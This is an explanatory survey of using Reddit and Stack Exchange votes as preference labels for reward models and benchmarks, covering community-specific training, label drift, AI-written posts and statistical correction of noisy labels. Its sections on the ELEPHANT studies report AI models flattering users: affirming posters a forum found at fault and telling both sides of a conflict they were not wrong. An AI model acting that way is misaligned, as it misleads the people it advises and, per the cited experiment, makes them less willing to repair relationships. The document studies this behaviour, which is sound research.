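Reddit's r/AskHistorians forum has strict rules on detail and sources that r/History lacks. A short, lively reply without sources may do well in r/History, but in r/AskHistorians users would probably downvote it or moderators would delete it. A researcher who collects votes from both forums could therefore get opposite labels for the same kind of reply.

For *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset to study differences between communities, with about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 forums. They selected pairs using Stanford's timing rule and required one comment to have at least twice as many upvotes as the other. They expect the same two comments to get very different votes in r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal. That is plausible, but the dataset can't show it directly, because both comments in a pair come from one discussion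 in one forum. Two forums' labels could also differ because people ask different questions there or because different people answer them.

### Telling a model which forum is voting

A model trained on pooled votes treats all voters as one audience. If one forum prefers answer A and another prefers B equally strongly, the model learns that the two are about equally good, which is wrong for both forums. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by putting the forum's name in front of the question. For a reward model, the loss becomes

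loss = −log σ(r(forum, question, chosen) − r(forum, question, rejected)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, but the same answer can now have a different value in each forum.

They also trained a language model, Llama 2 7B, with and without the names. They first trained it to imitate the preferred answers, then on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged which of two new answers would get more upvotes in the forum the question came from.

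| Topic | Reward model accuracy without name | With name | Language model with name beats one without | Right name beats a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% |

The forum's name improved the reward model's accuracy by 1.2 points at most. The forums' norms could still differ considerably, because a question often reveals where someone asked it, so the model can adapt without the name. Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped the language model more when a classifier had trouble guessing the forum from the question. The last column probably understates the harm of using the wrong forum's preferences, since the random name was that of a forum on the same topic,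 whose members could have similar tastes.

Human raters gave weaker support. They preferred the answers from the model with names 46.5% of the time and the others 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, but that comes from only 29 questions. The human results were mixed for the history forums, where GPT-4's ratings had shown the biggest improvement.

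The raters were also stand-ins for the forums' members. Kumar and colleagues recruited women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative, then asked them to predict each community's votes. About 42% of the raters were new to the forum they were judging and prepared by browsing it for a few minutes.

One r/Conservative question was a request for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The answer from the model without names included CNN, the New York Times and the BBC, while the model with names listed Reason, National Review, Bloomberg and Fox News. All the raters thought the second answer would get more upvotes. They may well be right, but their choice doesn't show which of these sources is more accurate.

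Later work models communities in more detail. *PrefPalette* (2025) describes each text by a set of attributes and learns how much weight each community gives them. It predicted Reddit preferences better than GPT-4o, especially in forums with well-established norms. Kumar and colleagues assume that everyone in a forum has the same preferences, because Reddit doesn't publish individual votes, but *CommunityBench* (2026), a set of tests built from Reddit data, includes a task that has models predict how opinion divides within a community.

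Information about the forum can also do harm. *KARMA* (2026) describes a reward model trained on Reddit votes that also received the forum's name and the time of posting. This improved its predictions on Reddit, but a language model trained with it performed worse and less consistently. According to the paper, this is because the forum and the time predict votes without revealing anything about good conversation in general. Kumar and colleagues wanted answers that suited a particular forum, and the forum's name is useful for that. But someone building a general assistant may be better off with a reward model that predicts Reddit votes less accurately.

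### From one topic to another

Stanford reports that a model trained on all 18 forums in its dataset predicts the preferred comment 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the forum. Because the model had trained on other discussions from every forum in the test, this range shows how predictable each forum's labels are, not how well they transfer to a new forum.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) reports the accuracy of Stanford's published model on seven of the forums, ranging from 65% on r/askbaking to 80% on r/asksocialscience. The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, since r/askbaking supplied 44,007 of the training pairs and r/asksocialscience only 2,706. The subject alone doesn't explain it either, because the model reached 72% on r/askculinary, another cooking forum. Baking questions may often have several equally good answers, so that luck decides more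 of the votes, or more of the baking pairs may have narrow score gaps.

Stanford says to expect poor results when a model trained on one forum judges answers from an unrelated one, such as a model trained on r/askculinary judging r/askcarguys, but it doesn't say how poor. That would make sense if the model has learned what cooks like to read instead of how to recognise a helpful answer. Anthropic's 2021 experiments had more encouraging results, but their models were also trained on several hundred pairs from the new task.

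### New readers and machine-written stories

Fein and colleagues tested whether labels from r/WritingPrompts hold for new readers and AI-written stories. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and ranked the stories with a reward model trained on Reddit votes. Then 46 crowd-workers in the US and UK compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%.

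This is well below the reward model's 78% agreement with Reddit labels, but the readers and the authors changed at the same time:

| Readers | Stories by Reddit users | Stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit voters | 78% | Not tested |
| Crowd-workers | Not tested | 57% |

If crowd-workers have different tastes from Reddit voters, agreement would fall even on stories by Reddit users. Agreement would also fall when Reddit voters judge machine-written stories if the reward model is bad at judging those stories. Results for the two empty cells would show how much each change contributed.

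The researchers also chose the pairs differently. Comparing the best of 64 stories with the worst should make the choice easier, as long as the reward model ranks them well. But picking extremes also favours stories that the reward model misjudges, and 64 stories by similar models may not differ much in quality.

Part of the drop from 78% to 57% may also come from how the two figures were counted. The 78% is agreement with a label based on many people's votes, while the 57% appears to be a share of individual choices, which vary more. If we leave out the 2% who chose neither story, readers chose the story the reward model scored higher about 58% of the time. If 58% of readers preferred that story in every pair, a majority of 11 readers would choose it in about 71% of pairs.

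Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had agreed with 73% of the Reddit labels without training on them, predicted the crowd-workers' choices no better than chance. This suggests that the new pairs were hard to judge, and that learning Reddit users' preferences wasn't the reward model's only problem. But the comparison slightly favors the reward model, because the pairs were chosen for having the largest differences in its scores.

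Fein and colleagues conclude that training on Reddit labels generalises to new prompts, while the 40% disagreement leaves plenty of room for improvement. The crowd-workers' preference for the model's choices is probably too large to be chance, so the Reddit votes do reflect something that other readers value, although it is unclear from 40 pairs how much.

### Forum verdicts as a moral baseline

On r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters reply with verdicts, and readers vote on the comments. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used these verdicts to measure sycophancy in AI models. It labeled each post with the verdict in the top comment and collected 2,000 posts whose writers were judged at fault and 2,000 whose writers were judged not at fault.

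On average, the eight models cleared 42% of the people the forum had blamed. In one case, a poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because the park had no bins. A commenter blamed the poster, but GPT-4o praised the intention to clean up.

A model may disagree with the forum because it is more lenient, not because it is flattering anyone. When the models had to reply with only a verdict, GPT-4o cleared 52% of the people the forum had blamed and blamed 5% of those the forum had cleared. Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared 18% and blamed 47%. Gemini looks much less sycophantic partly because it blames people more readily, and it agreed with the forum less often overall (68% against GPT-4o's 72%).

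The final version of *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 models with the forum's top-voted comments on 2,000 posts by people found at fault. For each of three behaviours, the score is

share of model replies that show it − share of human comments that show it.

Models offered emotional validation 50 percentage points more often than the human commenters, gave indirect advice 57 points more often, and accepted the poster's framing 34 points more often. GPT-4o labelled each reply for these behaviours, and its labels matched human annotators' labels at least 83% of the time.

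Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that AI models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases where the consensus was that the poster was at fault, compared with 0% for people. The 0% follows from that choice of posts, which makes people look strict. Suppose 30 of every 100 commenters sided with the poster on each post. The consensus would still be "at fault" every time, so the human figure would be 0%, although a randomly chosen commenter would affirm the poster 30% of the time. The models would then be 21 points more affirming than a randomly chosen commenter, rather than 51.

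### Is the forum right?

A more basic objection is that a popular verdict on one English-language forum isn't a moral truth. Cheng and colleagues accept this, calling Reddit an imperfect proxy whose judgments reflect Western, and particularly American, norms. They also cite earlier work showing that the forum finds a disproportionate share of posters not at fault, though other critics find Reddit users too harsh. If the forum is lenient, its "at fault" verdicts deserve more trust, because they come from people who usually give the poster the benefit of the doubt.

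Their main reply is a test that depends less on the forum's standards. They took 1,591 posts in which the forum had judged the poster not in the wrong, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other person's side. They argue that a model with any consistent standard should support only one side. On average, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B.

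This is a better test of flattery, but it still depends partly on the forum's judgment. r/AmITheAsshole has a separate verdict for conflicts in which nobody did anything wrong. The models could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault", so the only way to say that both people had behaved reasonably was to answer "not at fault" for each. The test counts this as sycophancy because the forum had sided with the poster against the other person. A model that never blames anyone would score 100% for sycophancy, even if its answers didn't depend on who was asking.

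In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the other person did wrong, clearing that person may be reasonable. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. The audit was a five-week course project, so it is better evidence that the rate needs correcting than of the exact size of the correction.

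As further support for their results, Cheng and colleagues ran a two-sided test on NormAd, a dataset about norms in different cultures. They also report that their findings about the at-fault posts hold when crowd-workers' judgments replace the forum's. The crowd-workers' agreement addresses the objection that Reddit users are unusual, but people from many backgrounds can still make the same moral mistake.

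Meng (2026), in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, questioned how to interpret the study. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* replied that any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison. People use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each. A forum of strangers passing judgment is a reasonable model for the outsider, but less so for an adviser who needs to keep someone talking.

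Some conclusions don't depend on the forum's verdicts being right. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Because the researchers randomly assigned the AI, they could measure its effect without knowing who was to blame. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 of the at-fault posts and 1,000 of the two-sided pairs to compare each model's replies in its chat interface with its replies through its programming interface. Both versions are judged against the same verdicts, so a difference between them can be real even if the verdicts are wrong.

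### Who votes

Stanford's documentation, last updated in 2023, cites a Pew Research finding that Reddit users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Fein and colleagues (2025) cite reports that Reddit users are also disproportionately educated and middle-aged. These descriptions cover Reddit as a whole. Stanford has no figures for the individual forums in its dataset, and the small minority of readers who vote may differ from the rest. Stack Overflow's voters are a narrower group because they are programmers who have earned the right to vote on the site.

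A skewed group of voters changes a label only if the missing people would have chosen differently. Suppose 60% of men and 35% of women prefer story A to story B. If 70% of the voters are men, A wins with

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 35% = 52.5%.

If equal numbers of men and women voted, A would get 47.5% and lose. A pollster would correct for the imbalance by giving women's answers more weight, but researchers can't do that with Reddit votes because they are anonymous.

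The skew matters most for claims about what people in general find funny, moving, helpful or fair. It matters much less for claims about whether code runs, although voters still influence which questions and answers end up in the data. It doesn't affect claims about the forum itself, such as how well a reward model predicts votes on r/WritingPrompts.

Labels can also hide a bias that a model shares with the voters. In the first version of *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues found that models were better at recognising fault when a post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to excuse the poster when it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. They say this exaggerates a pattern already present in the forum's verdicts. A benchmark built on those verdicts can detect the exaggeration, but it would mark a model's answers as correct if the model copied the forum's bias exactly.

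## Do the labels keep their meaning over time?

On Ethereum Stack Exchange, where programmers ask about software for the Ethereum blockchain, 52.2% of the questions from 2016 have an accepted answer, compared with 24.3% of those from 2025. The share of questions with at least one answer fell from 87.5% to 69.0%, while the share of answered questions with an accepted answer fell further, from 59.7% to 35.2%. Abdelaziz (2026) calculated these rates in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* from all 54,637 questions posted on the site from 2016 to 2025.

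The acceptance rate may have fallen because answers got worse or because askers stopped coming back to accept them. Abdelaziz couldn't tell which, because the data don't identify users. A researcher who treats every unaccepted answer as a failure would conclude that the answers had become much worse.

Labels can drift like this because the facts behind an answer change, different people ask and vote, the platform changes its rules, or AI starts writing the posts.

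### Did the askers change, or their judgements?

Abdelaziz used direct standardisation, which recalculates a later rate using the earlier mix of people. An invented site with two groups of askers shows how it works:

| Group | Share of questions, earlier | Accepted, earlier | Share of questions, later | Accepted, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced askers | 60% | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Newcomers | 40% | 20% | 60% | 15% |
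| Everyone | 100% | 38% | 100% | 27% |

The overall rate fell by 11 points, although it fell by only 5 in each group. With the earlier mix of askers, the later rate would have been

0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 15% = 33%.

So 5 of the 11 points (38% to 33%) come from changes within the groups, and the other 6 (33% to 27%) come from the growing share of newcomers.

Abdelaziz compared 2016–2022 with 2023–2025, when the actual acceptance rate was about 9.5 points lower. Askers with a reputation below 100 posted 41.0% of the questions in the earlier period and 65.8% in the later one. If the mix of reputations had stayed the same, the later acceptance rate would have been 35.3% instead of 29.7%, so the change in askers accounts for up to 59% of the fall. By the same calculation, changes in the mix of 22 topics account for less than 1%. These percentages apply to the fall between the two periods, not to the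 whole fall from 52.2% to 24.3%.

The 59% is an upper limit because the data give each person's reputation at the time of the download. People who joined in 2025 had only months to earn reputation, compared with ten years for those who joined in 2016, so some recent askers look like newcomers but will go on to earn more. The topic result also doesn't rule out that questions became harder within each topic.

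AI assistants can't explain most of the decline in accepted answers, because the share of answered questions with one had already fallen to 40.2% by 2022 and fell only another 5 points by 2025. A tick from 2025 may still mean that the answer worked for the asker, but a missing tick is now weaker evidence of a bad answer because nearly two thirds of answered questions have no accepted answer.

### Answers that go out of date

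The dictionary answer in the invented Python thread works because current versions of Python keep a dictionary's items in order. In an old version, the same line could scramble them, so whether the answer is correct depends on the reader's version. Readers see the same score of 25 whichever version they use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched comments written up to August 2017 for words such as "outdated" and "deprecated". They found 52,177 answers that someone had apparently called obsolete, and a manual check of a sample confirmed about 75% of them. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers. Users updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers, and the researchers found no case of an asker moving the accepted-answer tick to another answer.

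For 58.4% of the answers, the complaint came within a day of posting, so they were probably obsolete from the start rather than through drift. Most of the rest had fallen behind changes in programming languages and libraries. Some still worked with older software; one was valid only before version 3 of Rails, a tool for building websites. A benchmark that includes such an answer needs to specify which version the question is about. The study can't show how common obsolete answers are, because it included only those that someone had complained about.

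### Fewer questions and different people

Stack Overflow received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 969 in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Yearly totals fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Both sources use the site's public database, but their monthly figures differ. For June 2026, one reports 1,705 questions and the other 1,076. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper. The decline began well before ChatGPT, after a peak of about 207,000 questions in March 2014.

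The questions people still ask are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, so the share of advanced questions must have risen from about 13% to 58%. Labels collected in 2026 would therefore test different skills from labels collected in 2021, even if askers and voters applied the same standards.

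Many people have also stopped answering questions. In the sample in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), 4,506 of the 7,308 people who had answered questions before ChatGPT's release answered none afterwards, and only 611 new people started answering. Those who stopped had been less active than those who stayed.

Readers may also have new reasons to vote. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's latest survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported using the site to verify answers from AI. Someone checking a chatbot's answer may value a careful explanation more than someone who only wants to fix an error.

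Reddit has not had the same decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 advice forums with 90 hobby forums over the six months after ChatGPT's release. It estimated that posts in the advice forums rose 5.1% relative to the hobby forums, and ruled out a fall of more than 3.4%.

They also repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, and found differences as large as those that other studies had attributed to it. Posts in forums for idle curiosity, for instance, fell by 18% relative to the hobby forums after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at about that rate for years. Anyone who finds that votes changed after 2022 should likewise check whether they were already changing.

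### New rules

Five days after ChatGPT was released, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it, and many other Stack Exchange sites announced similar rules. In May 2023, moderators were told to stop relying on AI detectors, and from June to August they were on strike. Answers posted at different times that year therefore went through different kinds of moderation before readers voted on them.

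The ban was still in force in July 2026, and Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) applies it to all generative AI, including its use to reword a person's own answer. But the company has launched a trial site where AI agents share knowledge and verify solutions, and DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a tool meant to reduce the number of unanswered questions on the network. Researchers who collect Stack Exchange answers will need to check which of these sources their data come from.

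Reddit allows some automated accounts and, since March 31, 2026, has labelled their profiles "[App]", according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that suspicious behaviour, such as posting very fast, can trigger a check that the user is human. These measures may reduce bot votes, but they identify accounts rather than texts, so a person who pastes in a chatbot's reply gets no label.

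Stack Exchange and Reddit also differ in access to their data. Stack Exchange posts carry Creative Commons licences, and anyone can query the public database. Reddit sells licences to its content and sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged unauthorised use for training. Ibrahim and Zaki used Arctic Shift, a third-party archive of Reddit posts. Research on newer Reddit votes may depend on whether such archives survive.

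### How much of the text is AI-written?

Estimates of the share of AI-written comments on Reddit are low but uncertain. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector on 9 million long comments written between 2022 and 2024 in 51 forums. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector's confidence was at least 99%. The share was small overall, with monthly peaks of 6.3% in r/askscience and 8.5% in r/teenagers. Discussion forums, including r/ChangeMyView, had the lowest rates.

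Lowering the threshold to 95% doubled the estimate, so the true share could be much higher. But some of the flagged text in r/teenagers was repetitive, unpunctuated and older than ChatGPT, which suggests that the detector was partly flagging spam. False alarms matter a lot when the true share is small. The detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts in the months before ChatGPT, less than its false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

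Ibrahim and Zaki avoided much of this problem by comparing only the changes in detector scores between advice forums and hobby forums. By 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice forums, while comments showed no such difference. That is reassuring for datasets built from comments, but this comparison can't detect an increase in AI text that was equal in both groups.

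*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites. By early 2024, the words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. Among 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words, the largest rise was about 7%.

On the third of sites where authors and others had edited answers least, use of the words rose about 29% relative to comparison words, but it didn't change on the most edited third. Liu's figures don't show what share of answers AI wrote, and they don't include Stack Overflow.

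All these measurements end in 2024 or 2025, and AI text has since become common elsewhere on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to automated collection contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

Even a small share of AI-written posts can matter, because researchers usually collect the posts that succeeded. Suppose AI writes 50 of every 1,000 comments on r/ChangeMyView, and AI and human comments earn deltas at the rates in the Zurich experiment, about 17% and 2.7%. The 50 AI comments would earn about 8 deltas and the 950 human comments about 26. AI would have written 5% of all comments but about a quarter of those that earned deltas.

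Votes may have a similar effect. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the AI comments scored higher in 25 of those. The AI comments were longer, and the researchers didn't match AI and human comments by topic or author, so readers may not have preferred AI writing as such. But a reward model trained on those votes would learn to favour it.

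### Human baselines that move

Researchers often report how frequently a model beats the human answers on a platform. If those answers change in quality, the same model gets a different score. Suppose a model's answers and the human answers both have a value of 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so the model wins 50% of the time. If the next test uses human answers with a value of 0.5, the unchanged model wins

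σ(1 − 0.5) ≈ 62%

of the time. A reader who compared the two scores would see 12 points of progress that never happened.

The people who write accepted answers can change over time. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, users with a reputation of at least 10,000 wrote 48.5% of the accepted answers in 2016, 9.0% in 2024 and 23.6% in 2025, though the last figure comes from only 212 answers. Reputation isn't the same as skill, and earlier answerers have had longer to earn it. But the typical answerer's reputation was highest in 2020, so extra time can't fully explain the change.

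The human baseline can also rise, because people who write with AI may produce better answers than they would alone. If a model "beats humans" by less in 2026 than in 2022, part of the reason may be that some of the human answers were written with AI. Harder questions can also change the margin, since they can lower the scores of people and models by different amounts.

### Old data or new data?

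Using the same questions and human answers in every test keeps the baseline fixed. If the answers are old enough, they also can't have been written by a language model. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, used the r/ChangeMyView corpus by Tan and colleagues partly for this reason, since its comments date from before 2016. They had three models reply to the old posts. In 83% of cases, crowd-workers judged the AI replies more likely than the delta-winning human comments to change the poster's view.

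A drawback of using old discussions is that models have probably read them. Stack Overflow wrote on its blog, as quoted by Slashdot, that AI developers use its content for training, and Reddit claims, according to PPC Land, that its posts made up roughly a third of one major model's training data. A model that has memorized a thread can repeat the accepted answer or reuse the argument that won a delta, so the test partly measures memory.

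It is hard to tell how much this matters. Chen and colleagues found that eight models identified delta-winning replies in the same corpus only 54% to 59% of the time, so the models evidently hadn't memorized many of the labels. They could still have memorized the arguments, which would help them write replies even without the labels.

New data reduce the risk of leakage but may contain AI-written text, and some platforms produce little new data. Ethereum Stack Exchange had only 212 accepted answers in 2025, so a model's win rate measured on them would have a margin of error of up to about 7 percentage points.

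LitBench tries to limit leakage by training on stories from before January 2023 and testing on later ones, which keeps the test stories out of the reward model's training pairs. The model's 78% accuracy also suggests that voters' tastes on r/WritingPrompts hadn't changed too much for older votes to be useful. Measuring any loss of accuracy over time would require also testing the model on stories from before 2023.

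But the split comes only a month after ChatGPT's release, so AI may have written some of the test stories, while people wrote nearly all the training stories. The split date also doesn't prevent leakage into the language models that reward models are built on. A model trained on web text from 2024 could have had the test stories in its training data, and researchers were still using those stories in 2026. A later split would reduce this leakage, but it would probably also bring more AI-written stories into the test.

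## How can a researcher test whether a signal is good enough?

A researcher can test a signal by asking suitable people to judge a random sample of the items without seeing the votes, then comparing their judgments with the votes. The two need to match more closely when the votes serve as a benchmark's answer key than when they serve as training data, because random errors do more harm in an answer key.

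Suppose a team has 10,000 pairs of Stack Overflow answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair labelled as better, and wants to use them to compare coding assistants. It could check the labels in this order:

1. State the construct and the use. "Which answer solves the problem as asked?" and "Which answer do most visitors find useful?" can have different correct labels, so the team has to choose one before it can count errors.
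2. Draw a random sample of pairs and have experts judge them blind. The experts should see both answers together, in random order, without scores, names, dates or accepted marks. At least two should judge each pair separately, and they should run any code that runs.
3. Measure how often the labels match the experts' choices, and give a margin of error. If 150 of 200 labels match, the true rate is probably between 69% and 81%. The team should also report pairs with narrow and wide score gaps separately.
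4. Repeat the check on answers from a later period and from another community. A good result for Python questions from 2019 may not hold for database questions from 2026.
5. Try to predict the labels from length, posting order or the author's reputation alone. If always picking the longer answer matches 65% of the labels but only 52% of the experts' choices, the votes favour length more than the experts do. If posting order is the problem, a correction for exposure may help.
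6. If the team plans to compare a model with people, describe the human baseline in full. Readers need to know who wrote the human answers, when, how the team chose them, how many attempts each side had, and whether the people could have used AI.

Experts disagree too, so the team needs to know how often they agree. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked AI-written research reports for each task. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. Discussion can catch oversights, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, so both figures are worth reporting.

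Agreement can also look high just because one verdict is very common, as it was for the two NeurIPS committees. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports that AI judges agreed 84.3% of the time on whether legal answers were faithful to their sources, but after correcting for chance, they agreed less on this than on the other qualities they judged. Results are easier to interpret when pairs are in random order, because chance agreement is then 50%.

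### What wrong labels do to a benchmark

Suppose a label is right with probability q, and a model picks the better answer with probability a. With only two answers to choose from, the model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected score is

S = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q).

With q = 0.75 and a = 0.9, this gives 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect model scores 0.75, because it disagrees with every wrong label.

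Wrong labels also shrink the differences between models. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 65%, so a 10-point lead becomes 5 points. A researcher who tests the two models on separate sets of pairs then needs about seven times as many pairs to detect the difference as with perfect labels.

Solving the formula for a gives the model's true accuracy:

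a = (S + q − 1) / (2q − 1).

A score of 0.70 gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.9, as it should. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which allows different error rates for positive and negative cases.

The result is very sensitive to q. The sample of 200 pairs put q between 0.69 and 0.81. If q is 0.81, a score of 70% implies a true accuracy of 82%, but if q is 0.69, the same score implies 103%, which is impossible. A few hundred expert judgments may be enough to show that a benchmark is noisy but too few to correct its scores precisely.

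The same formula can allow for the experts' own mistakes. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two experts agreed about 80% of the time, which is what we would expect if each was independently right about 89% of the time. The experts matched the upvotes 62.4% of the time, so the upvotes would have been right about

(0.624 + 0.89 − 1) / (2 × 0.89 − 1) ≈ 66%

of the time. With only 65 questions, this is a rough estimate.

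### When a score is too high

If q, the share of labels that are correct, is 0.75, a model that scores 80% is suspicious. Out of 100 pairs, it can match at most 75 correct labels, so it must also have matched at least 5 wrong ones. If the test is large and the estimate of q is sound, the model has probably learned some of the voters' biases, such as a preference for long answers, and improving its judgment would then lower its score.

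*TamilEOT* (2026) applies this reasoning to a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking. One listener checked 197 clips, from which the researchers estimated that 97.1% of the labels were right. They warn that a model scoring much higher than that would be reproducing the labellers' errors. Their best model scored 86.13%, so label errors weren't yet the main limit on its score. Three of the listener's verdicts also turned out to be wrong.

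In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items on which stronger models were less likely to match the answer key. Most reward models matched 38% of the labels flagged as wrong, but one, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78%. That model may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks; the results don't show which. The method relies on strong models usually being right, so it could flag a correct label if they all shared a mistake.

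Independence can fail even when a model hasn't learned the voters' biases, because some pairs are harder for everyone. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that difficult and ambiguous examples are more likely to get wrong labels. Suppose half the pairs are easy and half are hard:

| Pairs | Label is right | Model is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
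| Easy | 95% | 99% | 94.1% |
| Hard | 55% | 81% | 53.1% |
| All | 75% | 90% | 73.6% |

The label and the model are right as often as before, but the expected score is 73.6% instead of 70%. Solving for a would give an accuracy of 97%, which is 7 points too high. Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) cites work showing that high correlation between the two tests' errors makes the new test look better than it is.

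Without an assumption about independence, the score is compatible with a wide range of accuracies. If 25 of 100 labels are wrong and a model matches 70, its accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. It is 95% if the model matched 70 correct labels and rejected all the wrong ones, and 45% if it matched all 25 wrong labels and only 45 correct ones. The team can narrow this range by checking the model's choices directly on the pairs the experts judged.

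The Stanford dataset shows why the kind of error matters. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 47.8% of its labels are noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer, another preference dataset. If those errors were independent, even a perfect judge of quality would match only about 52% of the labels, but Stanford's model matches about 73%. Either many of the flagged labels are right, or the errors follow patterns that a model can learn.

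### Correcting many votes with a few expert judgments

A researcher who wants to know an average can use experts to correct the votes. The method, called prediction-powered inference, starts with the average from a large set of cheap labels and subtracts the error measured on a small random sample that experts have also judged:

estimate = votes in the large set − (votes in the sample − experts in the sample).

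Say the team wants to know how often experts would prefer the longer of two answers. In its 10,000 pairs, voters preferred the longer answer 64% of the time. Experts then judge another 400 pairs drawn at random from the same source. In this sample, voters preferred the longer answer in 260 pairs (65%) and experts did in 220 (55%). Votes overstate the preference by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is

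64% − (65% − 55%) = 54%.

The margin of error depends on how often voters and experts disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 64 of the 400 (16%), the variance is

(0.64 × 0.36) / 10,000 + (0.16 − 0.10²) / 400 ≈ 0.0004,

which gives a margin of about 3.9 points. The 400 expert judgments alone would give 55%, plus or minus 4.9 points, and the team would need about 620 of them to match the corrected estimate. But if voters and experts disagreed on 100 of the pairs (25%), the corrected margin would also be 4.9 points. Ten thousand votes would then have added nothing.

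A refinement introduced in *PPI++* (2023) avoids much of this waste by choosing how heavily to rely on the cheap labels:

estimate = experts in the sample + λ × (votes in the large set − votes in the sample).

At λ = 0 the votes have no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original method. With 25% disagreement, the best λ in the example is about 0.5, which cuts the margin from 4.9 to 4.3 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap labels (here, the votes) are biased.

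Treating predicted labels as correct can produce a confidence interval that misses the true value, as it did in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method.

The correction is valid only if the expert sample is random. If the team sent experts only pairs with wide score gaps, it would underestimate the voters' errors on the other pairs. The sample can also be too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very few expert judgments, the method sometimes does worse than those judgments alone, and the paper's software requires at least 15. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of expert judgments a study needs.

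### Weighting noisy training data

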